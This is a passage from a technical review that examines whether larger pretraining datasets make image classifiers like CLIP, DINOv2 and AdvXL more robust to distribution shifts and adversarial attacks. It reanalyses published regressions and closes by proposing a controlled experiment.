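Wang and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data overlapped with the test images. CLIP's training images are unreleased, so they used YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with them. They converted the YFCC100M and test images into vectors with a CLIP network and treated pairs above a similarity threshold as duplicates. They then removed the duplicates from the test sets and measured accuracy again. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. They also found pictures on Google Images that were very similar or identical to some in ImageNetV2.

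The inference has three weaknesses. First, photographs with similar images on the web are likely to be typical, easy examples of their class, so removing them could lower any model's accuracy. Testing a supervised network on the same reduced set would show whether its accuracy drops as much. Second, the detector is also a CLIP network, which may mistake different pictures of the same kind of object for near-duplicates. Third, ImageNetV2 is the one natural shift on which CLIP has no advantage in raw accuracy over its supervised counterparts, so duplicates there would not explain CLIP ResNet-50's 25-point lead on ImageNet-R.

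The second kind of overlap is harder to detect and matters more for unforeseen attacks. Stimberg and colleagues suspect it only for PerspectiveComposition, but other obfuscations in their appendix are also consistent with it. The table compares CLIP ResNet-50 with the smallest BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also a 50-layer ResNet.

| Obfuscation | CLIP ResNet-50 (%) | BiT ResNet-50x1 (%) |
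|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk onto a blurred copy of itself | 75.3 | 50.9 |
| Image shrunk onto another photograph | 71.7 | 50.3 |
| Image in perspective on a black background | 76.7 | 37.5 |
| Halftone dots and lines | 33.3 | 60.4 |
| Colored pattern over a gray image | 23.4 | 57.8 |

CLIP is far ahead when the picture stays intact but appears smaller or at an angle, as often happens in web images, and far behind when a pattern breaks it up. CLIP may have this advantage because it saw similar images in training. Its training images may also show objects at more sizes, which would help with any shrunken picture even if none of those images contained screens or frames. To test the first explanation directly, researchers could remove images containing screens or frames from a public dataset like LAION, train a CLIP model on the rest and see whether the advantage disappears.

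LAION-C (2025) is a benchmark of new distortions designed to be unlikely to appear on the web, because web-scale training data may already include the older ones. This is a particular concern for ImageNet-C, since blur, fog and JPEG compression are common in ordinary photographs. A pretrained model that is more robust to these corruptions than its clean accuracy predicts may have seen similar images in training. That robustness is useful when users upload blurry pictures, but it provides little evidence about robustness to unforeseen alterations.

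## Separating pretraining data from model size and training recipe

Public models trained on more images usually have more parameters, newer architectures, longer training and heavier augmentation. Any of these could make a model more robust, so a trend among public models can't isolate the effect of the images. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, looked for classifiers that kept at least 90% of their clean accuracy under natural distribution shifts. The three that did were all trained on at least 400 million captioned images, with a contrastive objective, a large network and long training. No model lacking any of these four features passed, so the comparison can't show which of them matter. None of the models passed on artificial shifts such as blur, and the study did not test attacks.

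### A fit across 36 models

Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate data from model size statistically. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on six categories of altered images:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a pattern of circles laid over the image at four opacities
- seven grids of nested polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
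- the blur, noise and other corruptions of ImageNet-C
- the paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet-R

They call these black-box attacks, but none of the alterations depends on the tested model's outputs, so the results provide little evidence about optimized attacks. For each model, they averaged the attack success rate (ASR) within each category and then across the six categories.

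DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), at 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million curated images, while two large SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many had ASRs of 18.9% and 15.6%. Across all 36 models, a tenfold increase in training images was associated with an ASR 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with an ASR 13.4 points lower.

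These two trends overlap, because the number of images and the number of parameters have a correlation of 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, using principal component analysis. They took the logarithms of the two sizes and replaced them with two uncorrelated combinations, which roughly describe a model's overall scale and how much data it has for its size. They then fitted ASR to these combinations and converted the result back:

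ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

In this formula, ten times as many images lower ASR by less than half a point, while ten times as many parameters still lower it by 12.5 points.

The principal components do not improve the adjustment, because the method is equivalent to ordinary regression on the two logarithms when both components are kept. A new regression on the published ASRs gives the same slopes to within rounding. The correlation of 0.59 is between the raw sizes, while the logarithms used in the fit have a correlation of 0.65.

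The small data effect is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 3.7-point fall in ASR to a 2.8-point rise, so the fit is compatible with both no effect and the original 3.2-point fall. The sign depends on one unusual model, a linear classifier that Zimmerli and colleagues attached to a frozen masked autoencoder. This model reached only 52.3% clean accuracy and had the highest ASR of all, 65.8%. Without it, a tenfold increase in pretraining images is associated with a 0.9-point higher ASR.

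### Adding clean accuracy to the fit

Zimmerli and colleagues did not control for clean accuracy. ASR excludes images that a model misclassifies even when unaltered, but models with higher clean accuracy still tend to have a lower ASR. The paper's appendix gives the clean accuracy of every model, so it can be added as a third predictor. The next table shows the results with clean accuracy included. Each cell gives the change in ASR, in points, with its 95% interval in brackets.

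| Predictors | Ten times the images | Ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | −3.2 (−5.8 to −0.5) | |
| Parameters only | | −13.4 (−20.7 to −6.1) |
| Both | −0.5 (−3.7 to +2.8) | −12.5 (−22.3 to −2.8) |
| Both, plus clean accuracy | −3.3 (−5.6 to −0.9) | −5.9 (−12.7 to +0.9) |
| The same, without ImageNet-R | −1.8 (−4.2 to +0.5) | −5.8 (−12.6 to +1.0) |
| The same as row four, CLIP and SigLIP models only | −0.2 (−3.3 to +2.8) | −11.8 (−19.8 to −3.8) |

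Among models of equal size and clean accuracy, each tenfold increase in pretraining data seems to raise robustness by 3.3 points. This looks like robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts, but the last two rows give reasons to doubt it.

ImageNet-R contributes about 60% of the slope in the first row, though it is one of six categories. Models trained on web images have probably seen many paintings and sketches like those in ImageNet-R. Without ImageNet-R, the effect of data is smaller and its interval includes zero.

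The other problem is that the zero-shot models differ from the rest in more than data. The 16 zero-shot models (CLIP and SigLIP) have more training data than all but one of the other 20, but their clean accuracy averages only 72%, compared with 82% for the others. The regression predicts a high ASR for models with such low clean accuracy, and if their ASR is lower than predicted, the difference is counted as an effect of data. But these models also learned from captions and classify without ImageNet training, and ImageNet accuracy probably understates how well they recognize pictures like those they learned from. Among the zero-shot models, which all share these features, the effect of data almost disappears, although their training sets range from 400 million to 22 billion images.

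The intervals are also too narrow, because several sizes of one network aren't independent models. Still, adjusting for clean accuracy removes roughly half of the apparent effect of model size across the 36 models, which suggests that larger models have a lower ASR partly because they are more accurate.

DINOv2 shows the effect of size more directly, because all four versions were trained on the same images. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rises from 80.9% to 86.7%, and ASR falls from 32.6% to 10.3%, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because Meta trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest.

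### Pairs that differ mainly in their data

Three pairs of models in the same tables have nearly the same architecture and parameter count but different amounts of data. The fourth column shows the change in ASR expected from the difference in clean accuracy alone, using the slope from the fit to all 36 models (0.95 points of ASR per point of clean accuracy).

| Pair | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Expected change in ASR | Actual change in ASR |
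|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-Base, a self-supervised ViT | 1.2 million → 14 million | 85.5 → 86.2 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION | 413 million → 2 billion | 59.4 → 63.7 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 72.3 → 74.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |

BEiTv2 improved more than expected, MetaCLIP improved slightly more than expected, and the LAION model improved less. All three differences are smaller than a model's typical 7-point distance from the fit. About half of BEiTv2's overall improvement comes from two of the 24 tests: ASR fell from 77.9% to 49.9% on one polygon grid, and from 61.1% to 23.9% on cut-out objects on a noisy background. The second BEiTv2 also had an extra round of training with ImageNet-21K labels, so the two models differ in more than the number of images. The published names indicate that the models within each of the two CLIP-style pairs use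 different activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps inside the networks.

Comparisons on other tests are no more consistent. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports that ImageNet-21K pretraining made ConvNeXts and ViTs more robust to Lp attacks but made Swins less robust. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), pretraining the same ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R, though both datasets test natural shifts rather than attacks. For the second-generation ConvNeXt-Large, adding ImageNet-22K barely changed UA2. On the obfuscation benchmark, the BiTs gained much more from pretraining than the ViT did.

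### Curation and volume

Zimmerli and colleagues argue that data quality matters more than volume, with DINOv2 as their main example. The example is suggestive, but DINOv2 and SigLIP differ in more than data curation. DINOv2's developers selected images that resembled ImageNet, and its classifier learned from ImageNet labels, while SigLIP classified zero-shot. DINOv2-G has 86.7% clean accuracy, and the two large SigLIP models have 80.8% and 74.1%. On ImageNet-R, where resemblance to ImageNet photographs should help least, those SigLIP models have ASRs of 5.1% and 4.0%, compared with 17.9% for DINOv2-G.

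The same problem affects their comparison of data sources. At an equal number of images, models trained on web-crawled data have an ASR about 7 points higher than the others, though ASR falls at almost the same rate in both groups as the number of images increases. The web-crawled group consists largely of zero-shot models, so lower data quality is only one possible explanation for the gap.

Comparing CLIP models with each other removes that difference. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B, which Apple built by filtering web images for quality, had higher clean accuracy than the larger MetaCLIP model (78.9% against 74.2%). Its ASR was lower under faint circles (15.0% against 18.8%) but higher under the most opaque circles (87.7% against 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. If so, curation can raise clean accuracy while making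 a model more vulnerable to some unforeseen alterations.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled version of this comparison for natural shifts in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 design on six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and Shutterstock, using at most 15 million images in most runs. No source was best on every shift. For example, training on Shutterstock images gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while training on Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

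When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million Flickr images with 7.5 million from LAION, the models' effective robustness (robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts) fell between that of models trained on each source alone. Training on all 30 million images from both sources gave the same trend, so doubling the data raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

### What made CLIP robust to natural shifts

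Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used for classification and the contrastive loss.

To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, one study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It trained one ResNet-50 on these images with captions, as in CLIP, and another with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

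They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness using almost no language. They pretrained a ViT-B/16 on the YFCC-15M images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

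Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness by citing Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, who found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the more diverse distribution of CLIP's training images. Shi and colleagues' later results for YFCC models suggest that part of this effect comes from using ImageNet accuracy as the only predictor.

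### Why attacks could be different

Fang and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, and their result on random subsets may not apply to them. The argument depends on models trained on small and large datasets lying on the same line, but ordinary models do not follow such a line under L∞ attacks.

More images from the same source could help against an attack without raising clean accuracy much. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. It gives a weight of 1 to each of 100 useful pixels and, because it learned from few images, stray weights of +0.01 or −0.01 to 10,000 useless ones. If all the pixels vary independently by about one unit, the useful ones add random variation of about 10 units to the score and the useless ones about 1. The combined variation is about 10.05 units, so the stray weights barely affect clean accuracy.

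An L∞ attacker can change every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. The useful pixels then shift the score by 100ε and the useless ones by another 10,000 × 0.01ε = 100ε, so the weights on the useless pixels double the total shift. If more data removed those weights, the classifier would become much more robust at nearly the same clean accuracy.

Only experiments can show whether this happens in deep networks, and the ConvNeXt result with ImageNet-22K is a reason to doubt it. More data could also teach a network to use additional faint patterns that do predict the label, which would raise clean accuracy but give an attacker more to exploit. More diverse data might not help either, because no collection of photographs contains changes optimized against the finished model.

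### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Scale improves results against attacks much more when the training includes attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which reduces the computation needed by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Its largest model, with about a billion parameters, was trained on more than a billion images. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, where the previous best was 59.6%. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 26% to 64% for its robust ImageNet models at the same ε.

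The AdvXL model was trained only against L∞ attacks, but it scored 70.4% under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks, each about 13 points above the previous best. This is evidence of protection against unforeseen attacks, though L2 and L1 attacks are much more similar to the training attack than snow or warping is.

Some of the smaller AdvXL runs separate data from the other changes. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

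| Model | Training data and length | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1K | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-1K | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-Huge | ImageNet-1K | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-21K added, same length | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-21K added, longer | 77.2 | 58.3 |

Adding ImageNet-21K to the ViT-Large's training data, without increasing the total number of images it saw, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy under PGD by 1.4. Going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large raised accuracy under attack by about 1.2 points for each point of clean accuracy. At that rate, the clean gain from the added data predicts almost all of the gain under PGD. The ViT-Huge result suggests a larger role for data, because that model, trained without ImageNet-21K, has higher clean accuracy than the fourth model but is less robust. Each row comes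 from a single reported result, so differences of a point may be noise.

Larger datasets help less when ordinary pretraining is followed by adversarial training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found that pretraining on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K made ViTs about 16 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than starting from scratch, but the larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, was slightly worse. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), starting from ImageNet-21K weights also gave no additional benefit.

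Robustness depends heavily on the training objective. In *Double Visual Defense*, a successor to AdvXL, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on the same billion-image dataset as AdvXL. Its zero-shot accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. After brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, OpenAI's CLIP scored 74.9% and 42.5%, so ΔCLIP was 17.5 points more robust at nearly the same clean accuracy. But ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of longer adversarial training.

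### An experiment that would isolate scale

A direct test would train one architecture with one recipe and change only the number of pretraining images. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) comes fairly close. It tested ViTs and ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K and JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, using FGSM and PGD. However, the three datasets contain different kinds of images, so their number and their distribution changed together. A better design would have these steps:

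1. Take nested random subsets of one dataset, for example 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion images from DataComp-1B, where each subset contains all the smaller ones. Remove near-duplicates of the test images first. With ImageNet-21K, draw images from every class, since dropping whole classes would change the distribution.

2. Fix the architecture, augmentation and total number of images shown during pretraining. The smaller subsets will then repeat more often. A second set of runs with an equal number of repetitions would show how much the longer training adds. It is also worth using two model sizes, because the AdvXL results suggest that larger networks benefit more from additional data.

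3. Fine-tune every network on ImageNet-1K in the same way, so that all of them have the same kind of classifier. This avoids comparing zero-shot models with trained ones.

4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, including new draws of the subsets. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the largest that Stimberg and colleagues found for ResNet-50s, five seeds per subset give a margin of about 1 point on the difference between two subsets.

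5. Attack every network with the core ImageNet-UA attacks, using Auto-PGD, restarts and a second loss, at strengths that leave the networks with the least data well above zero. Test random settings of the same effects too.

6. Save networks at many points during pretraining, fine-tune each in the same way, and plot accuracy under attack against clean accuracy for each subset. Compare the subsets where their clean accuracies overlap. If the curves coincide, more images help only by raising clean accuracy. If the curve for a billion images is higher at the same clean accuracy, the additional images have made the network more robust than that accuracy predicts.

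Matching networks on clean accuracy could confound the amount of pretraining data with the length of training, because a network pretrained on a billion images may reach the chosen accuracy much earlier in training than one pretrained on a million. Varying the length of pretraining on each data subset would show whether early stopping itself changes robustness. The same setup could test the effect of curation by comparing random and curated subsets of equal size.

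The full experiment would need 20 pretraining runs for four subsets and five seeds, or 40 with two model sizes. A first version could use less compute by pretraining a small ViT on ImageNet-21K. The data would then span only about a tenfold range above ImageNet-1K, but that could still be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the fit to public models, which was 3.3 points per tenfold increase in data.
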